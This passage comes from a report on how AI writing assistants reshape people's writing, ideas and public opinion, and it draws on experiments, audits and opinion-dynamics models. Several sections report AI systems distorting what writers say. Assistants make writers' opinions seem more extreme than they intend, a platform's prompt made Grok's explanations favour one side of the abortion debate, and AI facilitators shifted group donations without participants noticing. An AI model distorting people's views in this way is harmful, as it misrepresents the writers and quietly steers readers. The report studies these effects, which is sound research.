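Most of the rise in AI-associated words happened in 2023, when the detector still flagged few pages. Some of that rise may reflect a change in which pages the archive collected, and the word list includes ordinary words such as "key" and "significant". The rise in em dashes came later and fits the spread of AI better.

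These figures don't show that people have adopted the habits themselves, because the whole increase in em dashes could come from text written by models. If a third of new pages are AI-written and everyone else still uses em dashes at the early 2023 rate, the AI pages would need about 22 per 10,000 words, or one every 450 words, to produce the 2026 average.

Speech is a better place to look for adopted habits, because people usually talk without a model's text in front of them. A Florida State University study found that some words AI tools use especially often have become more common in everyday spoken English (Afshar, 2025, *Chat Like a Bot*). The researchers call this a "seep-in effect". Speakers could have picked the words up from chatbots, from other people's AI-written text, or from a trend already under way. This kind of influence could reach people who never use an assistant.

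A phrase can become more common without reducing overall variety, so Sourati and colleagues measured variance directly. They scored the complexity of nearly 780,000 Reddit stories, local news articles and computer science abstracts, and tracked the variance in those scores month by month from 2018. The variance fell in all three sources after ChatGPT's launch.

It's less clear that AI caused the decline. Variance among the abstracts was already falling before the launch, although it fell faster afterwards. In local news, variance dropped abruptly at the launch, sooner than many reporters could have changed how they worked. The amount of detected AI text predicted later changes in variance for the abstracts and the Reddit stories, but not for local news. But the Reddit test used 20 months of past values from a series of only 83 months, which leaves little data to check the pattern.

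### Less distinctive grant proposals

*The Rise of Large Language Models* (Qian, Wen and colleagues, 2026), a study of research funding, is the field study that comes closest to measuring ideas. It covers about 5,700 confidential proposals from two US universities and the public summaries of about 131,000 grants from the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the National Institutes of Health (NIH). The researchers used each abstract's vocabulary to estimate what share of its sentences a language model had modified.

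They then calculated the average distance between each abstract's embedding and those of all the projects the same agency had funded the year before, and ranked these averages from 0 to 100. Among funded projects, those with high AI involvement ranked about 5 points lower at NSF and 4 points lower at NIH than those with low AI involvement.

The researchers compared each scientist's proposals only with that scientist's other proposals, so the result isn't just due to conventional scientists using AI more. Rewording doesn't seem to explain it either. Northwestern Innovation Institute's *AI is changing who wins research grants* reports that the positions of existing abstracts barely changed when the team had AI rewrite them. The institute concludes that the ideas themselves are converging.

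That conclusion is plausible, but the rewriting test can't show that AI suggested the more conventional ideas. Scientists might use AI for routine proposals and write the adventurous ones alone. The ranking also measures how similar new proposals are to last year's grants, not to each other, though proposals that all become more like the same past work will usually become more like each other too.

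Individual scientists may have good reason to accept the loss. At NIH, proposals with high AI involvement had a funding rate about 4 percentage points higher, while NSF showed no significant difference. Qian suggests in Northwestern University's *Chatbots are changing who wins research grants* (2026) that reviewers may favour incremental projects and that AI drafting may help proposals fit the expected template, but he calls this speculation. If he is right, reviewers' preferences are part of the cause, and changing the software would solve only part of the problem.

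### What seems to preserve variety

*Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025), a later version of Doshi and Hauser's experiment, found no loss of diversity when writers received story ideas from AI personas designed to differ from one another. Their stories were slightly less alike than those of people working alone, though the difference was not significant.

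With only 97 stories, the experiment could have missed a small loss. But its estimate for writers with one AI idea was 1.36 points lower than the original experiment's, and chance alone would produce a gap that large only about 1% of the time. Something about the new setup probably helped, but the participants also differed, so the personas may not explain the whole gap.

Other attempts to get varied text from models have had mixed results. Schaeffer and colleagues found that changing the prompt reliably raised the measured diversity of responses. Thennal and Hatzel tried telling models what to avoid and making their word choices more random, but neither made the models' stories much less alike. The two teams used different prompts and measures, which may explain the difference.

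The effect probably also depends on the task. *Evaluation of Large Language Models as Tools, Models, and Partners*, a 2026 review of creativity research, describes research in which an AI partner helped people with simple tasks but left them fixated on its ideas in complex ones. The review finds no single mechanism behind the loss of variety, so a remedy that works for short stories may not work for grant proposals.

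The persona experiment suggests that developers could help keep people's writing varied by having an assistant offer different starting points to different people. A writer can't arrange this alone because she doesn't know what the others received.

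## Do writers notice the changes, and does telling them help?

Writers often don't notice how an assistant has changed their text, and general warnings have so far made little difference. But writers also like much of what assistants do, so when someone keeps a change, it is hard to tell whether they overlooked it or liked it.

### Four things a writer can miss

Suppose the shopkeeper sends the polished version of her letter about Mill Street. She may not know that models tend to make opinions sound firmer. Even if she does, she may not notice that the model cut "I think" from this letter. If she notices that, she may still not expect her neighbours to take her for a confident campaigner. And by the time the council replies, she may remember the assessment of economic effects, which the model added, as her own idea.

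A warning about the model's habits would not show a writer which words had changed, how readers would react or where an idea had come from. In the experiments with one-sided inline suggestions, most writers did not even notice the tool's bias, and warning them about it did not reduce the shift in their attitudes.

### Spotting a changed claim

A small change is harder to spot when the text around it has changed too. In *Same Change, Different Meaning*, Kaliutau (2026) altered one claim in texts on 80 topics, changing how certain, frequent or precise it was, and had four language models judge whether the meaning had survived. The models wrongly approved the altered sentence 23 to 60 percentage points more often when it was part of a broader rewrite than when it was the only change. Giving them a short checklist of commitments to compare cut wrong approvals by 24 to 76 points. A writer checking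 a polished draft faces much the same task, though people may be better or worse at it than models.

People can miss much bigger changes. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 50 people to choose the better of two chatbot answers and then explain their choice. On a fifth of the trials, the next page presented the answer they had rejected as the one they had picked. Participants failed to report 91% of these swaps. One person chose an answer that linked the name "morning star" to Venus, but when shown the other answer, which called Lucifer a planet, praised it as "specific and accurate".

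These people were judging unfamiliar text they had not written, and they could no longer see the two answers side by side. Wu cites earlier research in which people caught between a third and a half of the swaps when the text concerned their own moral attitudes. Not reporting a swap also doesn't always mean missing it, since nine of Wu's participants reported none at the time but described the trick afterwards. Still, the experiment shows that people can give a sensible reason for preferring a text they never chose. A writer's explanation of why the AI version suits them is therefore weak evidence that they compared it with what they meant.

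Writers also seem to overestimate how much of their own style they put back when they edit AI text. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, Baumler, Bao and colleagues (2026) had 81 people edit AI drafts of personal texts such as wedding vows and apologies. Editing moved the drafts toward each person's style, not just toward human writing in general. But on an embedding-based measure, the edited drafts were still much closer to the model's style than to what the same people wrote alone. Participants felt the edited drafts represented their style just as well as their unaided writing did. The unaided texts were for different occasions, which may have made the gap look larger, and the measure may pick up habits that neither the writers nor their audience would care about.

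### How readers see the writer

*Measuring and mitigating persona distortions from AI writing assistance* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) has the most detailed evidence on readers' impressions. It is an expanded version of the paper described earlier and covers five experiments.

In the main study, 1,501 writers each gave their views on three political proposals, such as making COVID-19 vaccination compulsory. They rated their agreement from 0 to 100, listed their reasons as bullet points, and wrote a paragraph of at least 100 words. One of three models (Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3 or ChatGPT-4o) then wrote its own version of the paragraph from just one of those three inputs. Writers edited the AI paragraph in 23% of cases, usually only slightly. They preferred the AI paragraph in 63% of cases and their own in 16%. Convenience is unlikely to explain this choice, because they had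 already written their own paragraphs.

The 10,017 readers rated both versions blind. The main analysis left out cases in which the writer preferred their own version, since few people would send a text they like less. The AI-assisted paragraphs gave a different impression on all 29 of the dimensions that readers rated. The researchers also asked the writers how acceptable they would find various changes, where 50 means they were ambivalent:

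| What readers rated | Change with AI help, in points out of 100 | How acceptable writers found such a change, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| How informative the text was | +22.7 | 72.5 |
| How clear it was | +9.0 | 80.8 |
| How relevant it was | +8.3 | 71.7 |
| How extreme the writer's opinion was | +4.3 | 35.0 |

Writers also came across as more confident (+7.4), more optimistic (+9.5) and friendlier (+4.5). Readers saw more hope in the AI-assisted paragraphs (+8.9) and slightly less anger (−3.2) and disgust (−3.1).

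Some of the largest changes were in who readers thought the writer was. The odds that readers placed a writer in a higher education category were 5.3 times as high with AI help. For example, if readers judged 30% of unaided writers to have a degree, they would judge about 69% of AI-assisted writers to have one. The odds of seeming to have a higher income were 4.4 times as high, and the odds of seeming to be a native English speaker were 4.1 times as high. Readers' impressions of the writers also became more alike on 22 of the 29 dimensions, so the homogenization found in texts extends to how readers picture the writers.

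Röttger and colleagues found that AI help made readers' impressions of writers less accurate overall, judged against what the writers had said about themselves. This is better evidence that AI misrepresents people than a change in impressions alone, because a changed impression could be more accurate. Polishing a well-educated person's clumsy paragraph, for example, might bring readers closer to the truth. However, people's descriptions of their own confidence or openness aren't perfectly accurate.

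Readers' ratings changed more when the model had less of the writer's own material. Across the 20 qualities that readers rated on a 100-point scale, the average change in either direction was 10.2 points when the model received only the writer's agreement rating and 9.8 when it received bullet points. When the model had the writer's full paragraph, the average change was 5.9 points if it was asked to improve the paragraph and 4.5 if it was asked to rewrite it. Polishing therefore distorts impressions about half as much as drafting from notes. The three models differed little, with averages between 8.3 and 8.4.

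### Firmer paragraphs and more neutral essays

One experiment found that AI makes writers seem more extreme, while Abdulhai and colleagues found that people who relied heavily on a model wrote more neutral essays. Differences between the two experiments could explain both results.

The paragraph writers had already taken a position, and the model always received some version of it. This gave the model a side to argue, and a paragraph of 100 to 150 words left little room for the other side. The essay writers answered an open question and could ask for help before settling on an answer. Models often respond to an open question by first setting out both sides, as gpt-4o-mini did in the transcripts.

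The experiments also measured different things. Readers rated how extreme each paragraph seemed, while gpt-4o sorted the essays into for, against and neutral. The share of neutral texts and the average extremity can rise at the same time. For example, two of ten writers might start 10 points from the midpoint of a scale and the other eight 25 points from it. If a model moves the two to the midpoint and the eight out to 32 points, there are more neutral texts, but the average distance from the midpoint rises from 22 to 25.6 points.

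The evidence for more extreme paragraphs is stronger because it comes from comparing two texts by the same person, whereas the heavy users in the essay study chose to rely on the model. Researchers could settle the matter by having the same people write on the same question and randomly deciding whether the model is given their position first.

### What readers do with the impression

Two further experiments tested whether these impressions affect how readers behave. In a game with 802 readers, each received 20p per round and could give some of it to the author of a paragraph. Readers believed the author would receive three times what they gave and could return some, so giving more was a sign of trust. They gave AI-assisted authors 1.56p more on average than unassisted authors. In the other experiment, 7,996 readers rated their agreement with a proposal before and after reading a paragraph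 about it. On a 100-point scale, AI-assisted paragraphs moved readers 1.41 points further toward the paragraph's position than paragraphs people had written alone.

Both effects were larger where AI had changed readers' impressions more:

| Change in readers' impressions | Extra money given to AI-assisted authors | Extra persuasion from AI-assisted paragraphs |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.58p | No significant difference |
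| Large | 2.49p | 2.87 points |

The study's design doesn't establish that the distortion makes AI-assisted writing more trusted and persuasive, as Röttger and colleagues suggest it does. They sorted pairs of paragraphs by how much the two paragraphs' earlier ratings differed, including ratings of clarity and informativeness. The pairs with the largest differences probably include many in which the writer's own paragraph was weak. In those pairs, readers would find the AI version more convincing even if it represented the writer perfectly.

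Readers can't easily correct for AI help because they often don't know it is there. In *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026), participants identified 43% of the posts that a model had altered and 67.3% of those that people had written alone. Asking the model not to sound like AI did not make its posts harder to detect.

### Warnings, instructions and a better filter

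Röttger and colleagues tested the warnings mentioned earlier in a follow-up with 669 new writers. Some read about changes that earlier writers had disliked, such as seeming more extreme, while others read about changes that earlier writers had welcomed, such as clearer writing, or about both kinds. They had to acknowledge the message before editing the AI paragraph and again before choosing between the two versions. The warnings did not reliably change what writers edited or preferred.

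Writers who received no message edited 23.1% of the AI paragraphs and preferred 57.8% of them to their own. Each message went to between 154 and 185 writers, which is probably enough to detect a large difference but may be too few to detect one of a few percentage points.

More specific help might still work. Kaliutau's checklist, for example, directed the models to particular kinds of claims.

A general notice may also do little for readers. Serrano, Pantelidou and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human Sensitivity to Gender Biased AI-Generated Content*, asked 122 Spanish speakers to rate statements about men and women, half of which were biased statements from Google's autocomplete. Telling participants that AI had generated some of the statements did not significantly change how much they agreed with the biased ones. They did not know which statements the notice referred to, so a label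 on each one might have worked differently.

Changing the assistant could save writers from having to check its text. In a third experiment, with 769 writers and 2,543 readers, Röttger and colleagues tried to stop AI from making opinions seem more extreme. The models worked only from bullet points, and with no intervention their paragraphs made writers seem 7.4 points more extreme. When the researchers added a 113-word instruction that described the problem and asked the model to preserve the writer's position, the figure was still 6.2 points, a difference that could be due to chance.

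A filter worked better. The researchers had the model write several candidate paragraphs, then used two reward models trained on the earlier ratings. One predicted where readers would place each candidate on a scale from 0 (against) to 100 (in favour). The other used the bullet points to predict where readers would place a paragraph the writer had written alone. The software compared how far each prediction was from the midpoint:

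excess extremity = |candidate − 50| − |writer − 50|

Suppose the prediction for the writer is 70, which is 20 points from the midpoint of 50. A candidate paragraph at 85 is 35 points from the midpoint, so it is 15 points too extreme. The software would instead pick a candidate at 66, which is only 4 points too moderate. It penalised excess extremity about one and a half times as heavily as excess moderation because more writers had objected to seeming extreme. The formula doesn't account for which side a paragraph takes, so a candidate at 30 would count as a perfect match for this writer, though a model working from the writer's own reasons is unlikely to generate a paragraph for the opposite side.

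The filter reduced the effect by 54.6%, to 3.4 points, but writers preferred the AI paragraph to their own in only 48.8% of cases, down from 58.9%. The filter also weakened changes that writers welcome, such as the gains in confidence (27.3% smaller) and clarity (26.9% smaller). Readers who found a paragraph extreme also tended to find it confident and clear, so selecting less extreme paragraphs reduced confidence and clarity too. A company that wants people to keep using its assistant therefore has little reason to install such a filter.

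### Remembering whose idea it was

A writer who knowingly accepts a suggestion may later forget where it came from. *The AI Memory Gap* (Zindulka, Goller and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of memory, called source memory. In the study, 184 people each came up with 40 short ideas for solving problems such as plastic waste in the ocean, then wrote a sentence about each. They used a chatbot for half of the ideas and half of the sentences, so some items had AI help with both, some with only one, and some with neither. About a week later, they saw the sentences again, mixed with 20 they had never seen. For each one they remembered working on, they said whether they had come up with the idea alone or with AI help, and likewise for the wording.

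| Source of the idea | Source of the sentence | Correct about the idea | Correct about the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writer | Writer | 92.4% | 91.5% |
| AI | Writer | 37.7% | 79.0% |
| Writer | AI | 64.0% | 80.0% |
| AI | AI | 79.3% | 89.2% |

People were worst at recognizing an AI idea that they had put into their own words. When both the idea and the sentence were theirs, the odds of correctly identifying whose idea it was were about 12 to 1. When only the sentence was theirs, the odds fell 95%, to about 0.6 to 1.

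A result of 37.7% is worse than a coin toss, so participants were not just guessing. The researchers showed them only the finished sentences, not the original ideas, and 58.2% of participants said that writing style could help them decide. Someone who recognized a sentence as their own may have assumed that the idea was theirs too. Participants did have some memory of where the ideas came from, because among the sentences they had written alone, they claimed 92.4% of their own ideas as theirs, compared with 62.3% of the chatbot's.

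For AI ideas they had put in their own words, they were also no more confident when they were right than when they were wrong, and their confidence averaged 80 out of 100.

The task probably makes these mistakes more likely than they are in ordinary writing, where few people switch a chatbot on and off across 40 short items and most could look up the conversation afterwards. But people also return to documents after much longer than a week, and an idea that has gone through several drafts may be even harder to trace. If a journal or employer asks how someone used AI, that person could answer honestly from memory and still leave out the model's most important contribution. Zindulka and colleagues recommend revision histories that show which passages came from AI, and notes on where the ideas came from.

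### Claiming a text that does not feel like one's own

Poor memory can't explain every failure to acknowledge the AI. In *The AI Ghostwriter Effect*, Draxler, Werner and colleagues (2023) asked 30 people to post four postcards from New York on a website. Participants wrote one themselves, and GPT-3 wrote the other three. They could change up to 30 words in one of these, chose another from three options, and had to accept the last as it was. Afterwards, they said whether each text should belong to them or to the AI.

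Participants tended to say that the AI postcards belonged to the AI, and editing or choosing a text did not significantly change this. Yet only six or seven of the 30 mentioned AI in the author field on each kind of AI postcard, and most signed their own name.

In a second experiment, 96 people saw a menu of possible authors that included "AI", and 71 of them chose an AI option for a postcard they could not edit. In the earlier experiment, only 7 of 30 had mentioned AI on such a postcard. Seeing the option probably reminded people that they could credit software. The menu may not explain the whole increase, because participants in the second experiment were also asked to credit a postcard supposedly written by a person called Sasha, which drew more attention to authorship. Seventy-nine people credited Sasha.

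Their reasons suggest many saw no need to mention AI. One called it "really just a tool to say what the writer wants to say", and another thought readers would be offended. Both experiments took place in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot, and nobody received the postcards, so the numbers are weak evidence of what people do today. Even so, some participants signed the text as their own when they knew a model had written it.

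### Overlooked or accepted?

There is a good case that writers knowingly accept the changes. In the main experiment by Röttger and colleagues, writers could compare their own paragraph with the AI version, and they usually preferred the AI version. In about a third of all comparisons, they preferred it and said it reflected their opinion better. Many people find it hard to put a view into words, so a paragraph that states their reasons clearly may well represent them better. The changes writers found most acceptable also tended to be the largest. Telling writers about the drawbacks did not put them off, but weakening the benefits did. In the study by Abdulhai and colleagues, heavy users noticed that their essays sounded less like them, yet they were about as satisfied as everyone else.

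But choosing a whole paragraph doesn't necessarily mean agreeing to every change in it. On average, writers rated the idea of AI making their opinions seem more extreme at only 35 out of 100, then approved paragraphs that did so. They never saw the readers' ratings, so they had to guess how they came across. Wu's experiment suggests that their reasons for preferring the AI version could be sincere even if they hadn't compared the versions carefully. Feeling in control, as the people interviewed for *Reactive Writers* also did, doesn't show that someone has noticed what changed.

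The drop in preference under the filter doesn't settle the question either. Writers may have liked those paragraphs less because they could see that the writing was less clear and confident. If so, they value clarity and confidence, but they might not knowingly accept seeming extreme to get them.

The evidence therefore supports the view that writers knowingly accept changes to clarity and, to some extent, the loss of a personal voice. There is much weaker evidence that they accept changes in how extreme their opinions seem, which they say they don't want and may not be able to detect. Researchers could test this by showing writers how extreme readers found the original and polished paragraphs before asking them to choose one. Suppose the shopkeeper puts her support for closing Mill Street at 70 out of 100, and learns that readers of the polished letter put it at 85. If she sends that letter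 anyway, she has accepted the change, but if she puts "I think" back in, she probably hadn't realized that removing it made her support seem stronger.

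## Do small changes add up across many writers?

Small changes could add up when many people use assistants that lean the same way, because the changes don't cancel out. A mathematical model shows how conversation could turn them into a larger shift in opinion. But no study has yet measured a change in public opinion caused by writing assistants. The closest evidence from real people comes from scientific peer review and small groups talking online.

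### Why a shared assistant differs from many editors

Human editors change meanings too, but changes in random directions mostly cancel out across many writers. Suppose 10,000 people write letters about closing Mill Street, each with a different editor, and each letter gets a score from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour). If each editor moves a letter by 0.10 in a random direction, the average score typically moves by about 0.10/√10,000, or 0.001. An assistant that moves every letter by 0.03 in favour changes each one less, but it moves the average by the full 0.03.

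Human editors at one newspaper may share a style guide and a political outlook, so they aren't fully independent. But a single model can edit for millions of people who read different papers. Switching to a rival model may not help much, because the models in the editing audit by Tsirtsis and colleagues mostly leaned the same way.

### How a small lean could grow

To study what happens when people read and respond to edited posts, Tsirtsis and colleagues extended a model that Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen published in 1990. In the original, people partly keep the opinion they started with and partly adopt the opinions of those around them. In the extended version, an AI edits each opinion before anyone else sees it:

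xᵢ(t + 1) = λ · xᵢ(0) + (1 − λ) · Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ · f(xⱼ(t))

f(x) = m · x + (1 − m) · ν

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| xᵢ(0) | Person i's original opinion, from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour) | 0.50 for everyone |
| xᵢ(t) | Person i's opinion after t rounds of discussion | Calculated below |
| λ | Stubbornness, the weight a person gives to their original opinion | 0.2 |
| Wᵢⱼ | The share of person i's attention that goes to person j | Any shares that add up to 1 |
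| Σⱼ | An instruction to add up over every person j | |
| f(x) | The stance of the message the AI makes from opinion x | Calculated below |
| m | How much of the writer's opinion survives the edit | 0.9 |
| ν | The opinion that the AI leaves unchanged and pulls others toward | 0.8 |

Stubbornness can differ from person to person in the full model, but here everyone has the same λ.

Suppose the whole town starts undecided about Mill Street, at 0.50. The assistant turns that opinion into a message at 0.9 × 0.50 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.53. Everyone then reads messages at 0.53 and updates to 0.2 × 0.50 + 0.8 × 0.53 = 0.524. In the next round people write from 0.524, the assistant adds its lean again, and the process continues:

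| Round | Opinion | Stance of the messages |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.500 | 0.530 |
| 1 | 0.524 | 0.552 |
| 2 | 0.541 | 0.567 |
| 3 | 0.554 | 0.578 |
| 10 | 0.583 | 0.604 |
| Settled | 0.586 | 0.607 |

To find where opinions settle, set the new opinion equal to the old one and call both x:

x = λ · x(0) + (1 − λ) · (m · x + (1 − m) · ν)

Moving every term with x to the left gives

x · (1 − m(1 − λ)) = λ · x(0) + (1 − λ)(1 − m) · ν

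and so

x = (0.2 × 0.50 + 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.8) / (1 − 0.9 × 0.8) = 0.164 / 0.28 ≈ 0.586

Over many rounds, opinions move by a total of about 0.086, nearly three times the 0.03 that the assistant adds to a message in one pass. The shift grows because people pass it on. The first round moves opinions by 0.024. In each later round, 72% of the existing shift (0.9 × 0.8) carries over and the assistant adds another 0.024, so the total approaches 0.024/(1 − 0.72) ≈ 0.086.

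Tsirtsis and colleagues prove a more general version for people who begin with different opinions. It requires that everyone is equally stubborn and that the attention each person receives also adds up to 1, as it does among friends who influence each other equally:

shift in average opinion = (1 − λ) / (λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m)) × average shift from one edit

The result depends heavily on how stubborn the townspeople are. With m at 0.9, conversation amplifies the lean only if λ, the weight they give their original opinions, is below about 0.47. With λ at 0.5, their opinions would end up 0.027 higher, slightly less than the effect of one edit on a message. With λ at 0.8, they would move by only 0.007.

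### Simulations on real networks

In reality, only some people use an assistant, and the effect of its edits isn't linear. Tsirtsis and colleagues therefore ran simulations on a real part of the Twitter network, with about 81,000 users and 1.8 million follower connections. They used gemma-3-12b-it's actual edits of tweets to estimate how it changes posts, then simulated it editing everything written by a randomly chosen share of users. The users' opinions were invented. On abortion, for example, 40% started out leaning in favour and the rest against.

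Without AI, average opinion on abortion stayed on the "against" side. It became more favourable as the share of AI users rose, which matched the direction of the model's edits. Across topics, opinion shifted more on those where the edits leaned more strongly. Similar patterns appeared on parts of the Facebook and Google Plus networks.

The opinions of people who never use the assistant can shift too, because they read what its users post. In the Mill Street example, if 60% of the messages everyone reads were edited, opinions would settle at about 0.558 for both users and non-users.

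In simulations on abortion where 60% of people used AI, average opinion shifted by up to 8.9 times the average effect of a single edit. That is the largest ratio across many settings, and it probably requires people who are very easily swayed. Whatever the value of m, the simple formula gives a ratio that high only if λ is below about 0.10, meaning that people give at least 90% of the weight to what others say. With λ at 0.3, the average in the team's main simulations, and m at 0.9, the formula gives a ratio of 1.9.

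The team also simulated people who became less stubborn when those around them disagreed, and who used AI less when their own opinions were strong. The shift was larger when strong opinions reduced AI use more sharply. The paper does not explain this result, which is surprising because less AI use meant a smaller shift in the main simulations.

### What the model leaves out

Researchers have tested the original Friedkin–Johnsen model against experiments and real-world data, but nobody has tested the version in which an AI edits people's posts. Several of its assumptions probably exaggerate the effect. The simulated users publish every edit and discuss the same subject for 100 rounds, with no outside news. Readers take each post at face value, even if they know that assistants exaggerate. The simulations also use a small model whose edits changed which side a tweet took far more often than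 edits by OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna did.

The model also leaves out any effect an edit has on the writer, and includes only its effect on the people who read the message. The experiments with inline suggestions found that writers' own attitudes shifted too, so writing assistants could have more influence than the model predicts.

The simulations' opinion scale is also weak, because it uses the classifiers' confidence that a post is in favour to measure the opinion a reader takes from the post. The two can differ, as they did for the tweet about becoming a vicar.

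Röttger and colleagues found that AI help made readers rate writers as more extreme. If that happens equally on both sides of an issue, average opinion might not move, but the two sides would seem further apart. The simple formula can't produce that result, because an m below 1 always brings messages closer together.

Simulations with language models in place of people have produced larger effects. *Bias Amplification in Multi-Agent Network* (2026) compared a mathematical model of opinion change, the Friedkin–Johnsen model, with discussions among copies of Meta's Llama 3.2, some of which had been given a biased position. Opinions changed gradually in the mathematical model and more sharply in the discussions. But opinions on vaccine mandates also shifted when the researchers set the bias to zero, a shift they attribute to Llama's own leanings. The discussions may therefore reveal more about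 Llama than about how people respond to arguments.

Tsirtsis and colleagues recommend a large study of users on a real platform. To measure a change in public opinion, researchers running such a study would have to give the assistant to some communities and not others, then survey people in both, including those who never used it.

### A platform can choose the direction

The lean doesn't have to be an accident of training. X's "Explain this post" feature uses its Grok model to add context for readers. Tsirtsis and colleagues recreated the feature from instructions X published and ran it on 78 posts about abortion, half pro-choice and half pro-life. It returned 1,170 claims, which another model sorted by stance. Most of the claims about pro-life posts supported the post's position, compared with 35% for pro-choice posts, where most claims were neutral. After adjusting for repeated claims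 about the same post, the gap in support was 24 percentage points.

One line in X's instructions, a request for "truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives if necessary", accounted for most of this gap. ("Based" is slang for unafraid of what others think.) Without that line, the remaining bias was no longer statistically significant. The audit covers only one topic and posts from 2016, and the feature helps readers rather than writers. Still, it shows that an instruction can favour one side of the abortion debate without mentioning abortion.

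In the conference version of their paper, Tsirtsis and colleagues conclude that platforms can easily control such biases through the instructions they give a model. But instructions may work better for steering a model than for making it neutral. When Röttger and colleagues told models to preserve the writer's position, the paragraphs still made writers seem almost as extreme as they did without that instruction.

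In July 2026, LinkedIn replaced the post-improvement feature that inspired the editing audit. The new tool is a proofreader meant to leave the user's voice alone (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *LinkedIn adds a ‘seems like AI slop’ button*). That should help, since models change much less when asked only to correct errors. But people can still paste their posts into a chatbot. Quiroz-Gutierrez cites an estimate by Pangram, a company that sells an AI detector, that 40% of long LinkedIn posts and 30% of short ones are entirely AI-generated.

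### Peer reviews at an AI conference

Peer review is one real task that many people use AI for. At ICLR 2026, reviewers scored each paper from 0 (strong reject) to 10 (strong accept) and explained their scores in writing. In *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated*, Emi (2025) reports that Pangram's detector classed 15,899 of the reviews as fully AI-generated and found at least some AI involvement in more than half.

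Abdulhai and colleagues compared about 18,000 of these reviews, from roughly 9,000 papers that each had one review classed as fully human and one classed as fully AI. The pairing matters because AI reviews may be unevenly spread across good and bad papers.

According to the paper's abstract, AI reviews gave scores a full point higher than human reviews, but the averages in the results section are 4.43 for AI reviews and 4.13 for human ones, a gap of 0.30. Reviewers could choose only even numbers, so a gap of 0.30 would result if 15% of the AI reviews had scored one step (two points) higher. The full-point gap in Pangram's data is between two kinds of paper, with AI reviews scoring human-written papers a point higher than AI-generated ones, according to Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025).

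If 21% of all reviews scored 0.30 higher because of AI, the average score across the conference would rise by only about 0.06. An equal rise for every paper would leave their ranking unchanged, but some papers get an AI review and others don't, so the higher scores could affect decisions on papers near the acceptance cutoff.

Human and AI reviewers differed more in their reasons than in their scores. Abdulhai and colleagues had gpt-4o label the strengths and weaknesses in each review. Human reviews were 58% more likely to criticise a paper's clarity and 32% more likely to comment on its relevance. AI reviews were 136% more likely to mention reproducibility and 84% more likely to mention scalability, meaning whether a method would still work on larger problems. If authors write for their reviewers, AI reviews could gradually change what authors work on, though the study did not test this.

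The paired reviews cover the same paper but come from different reviewers. Emi interprets the higher scores as a sign that reviewers left the judgement to AI, because using AI only to reword their own opinions should not change the scores. But reviewers who hand the work to AI may be busier, less expert or more lenient to begin with. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to record each reviewer's score before the AI wrote anything.

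The results also depend on Pangram's detector. The company ran it on ICLR reviews from 2022, before ChatGPT was released, and it didn't class any of them as fully AI-generated. False positives therefore probably don't explain the results, although Pangram was testing its own product. The detector also analyzes only the wording, so a reviewer who read the paper carefully and had a model write up their detailed notes could be classed the same way as one who never opened it.

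ICLR allowed reviewers some use of AI as long as they disclosed it and took responsibility for the result. Abdulhai and colleagues mistakenly describe AI use as forbidden, which should have made reviewers careful.

### Groups that decide or debate together

In a Google DeepMind experiment, *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026) had 879 people discuss in groups of three how to divide real donations between charities, with $7,200 at stake in total. Most groups had an AI facilitator in the chat. The facilitators shifted the share going to certain charities by up to 5.5 percentage points, but did not significantly improve group agreement.

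Participants still preferred having a facilitator, mainly because they said it made the discussion more inclusive, but neither the survey nor the transcripts showed more equal participation. They also reported more trust in the process under the same conditions in which the facilitators had influenced the result. The 5.5-point shift was the largest and isn't typical, and unlike a writing assistant, a facilitator speaks openly as an AI instead of through someone else's text. Even so, as in several of the writing studies, people's satisfaction didn't reliably show whether the AI had influenced them.

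AI suggestions can also help people who disagree keep talking. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation* (Huq, Claggett and Shirado, 2026) reports an experiment in which 711 people discussed divisive political topics in small chat groups. They talked for four three-minute rounds and could change groups after each one. Some received no AI suggestions. Others received suggested messages from GPT-4o that either argued firmly for the participant's own position or did so while acknowledging what others in the group thought.

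The researchers measured segregation as the correlation between the opinions of people in the same group, which is higher when like-minded people gather. This correlation fell by 0.135 among people whose AI suggestions acknowledged others, and stayed flat or rose slightly among people without AI. Suggestions that argued only for the user's own side did not significantly change the correlation, but the average opinions of different groups moved further apart. The assistant that made these one-sided suggestions had instructions to reinforce people's views even if this was divisive, so an ordinary assistant might do less harm.

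Telling people to acknowledge others and find common ground, without suggesting any messages, did not reduce segregation. Discussions with suggested messages were friendlier, and groups tended to be more mixed after friendlier and busier discussions. People sent 96.3% of the suggestions they used without changing a word. Those who relied on AI most also sent the most messages, so a minority of heavy users could influence a discussion out of proportion to their number. The simulations by Tsirtsis and colleagues don't include this effect, because the simulated users don't post more when they have AI help.

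Only 6.4% of participants changed their stance during the experiment. The AI mostly changed who talked to whom, so the result doesn't contradict the opinion model, which keeps those connections fixed. Mixed groups wouldn't necessarily protect people from a shared lean either. In the simple version of the model, where friends influence each other equally, average opinion shifts by the same amount whether people talk mainly to those who agree with them or to those who don't.

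## What happened in the medical ghostwriting scandals?

In the 1990s and 2000s, drug companies hired firms to draft papers containing their marketing messages, which many different academics then signed. Doctors read these papers as independent expert opinion. A ghost author contributes substantially to a paper that doesn't name them, while a guest author signs one without contributing enough to deserve authorship. Many of these papers seem to have had both. The academics' signatures were valuable because, as Gøtzsche argues in *What Should Be Done To Tackle Ghostwriting in the Medical Literature?*, good names give papers credibility.

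### How Wyeth and DesignWrite made a paper

Wyeth sold Premarin and Prempro, two hormone treatments for menopause. More than 14,000 plaintiffs brought claims over breast cancer they developed while taking Prempro. About 1,500 documents from the litigation show how Wyeth and a writing firm, DesignWrite, promoted the drugs. Fugh-Berman (2010) used these documents to reconstruct the process in *The Haunting of Medical Journals*. She was a paid expert witness in the litigation, but nobody paid her for the article, and the documents are public.

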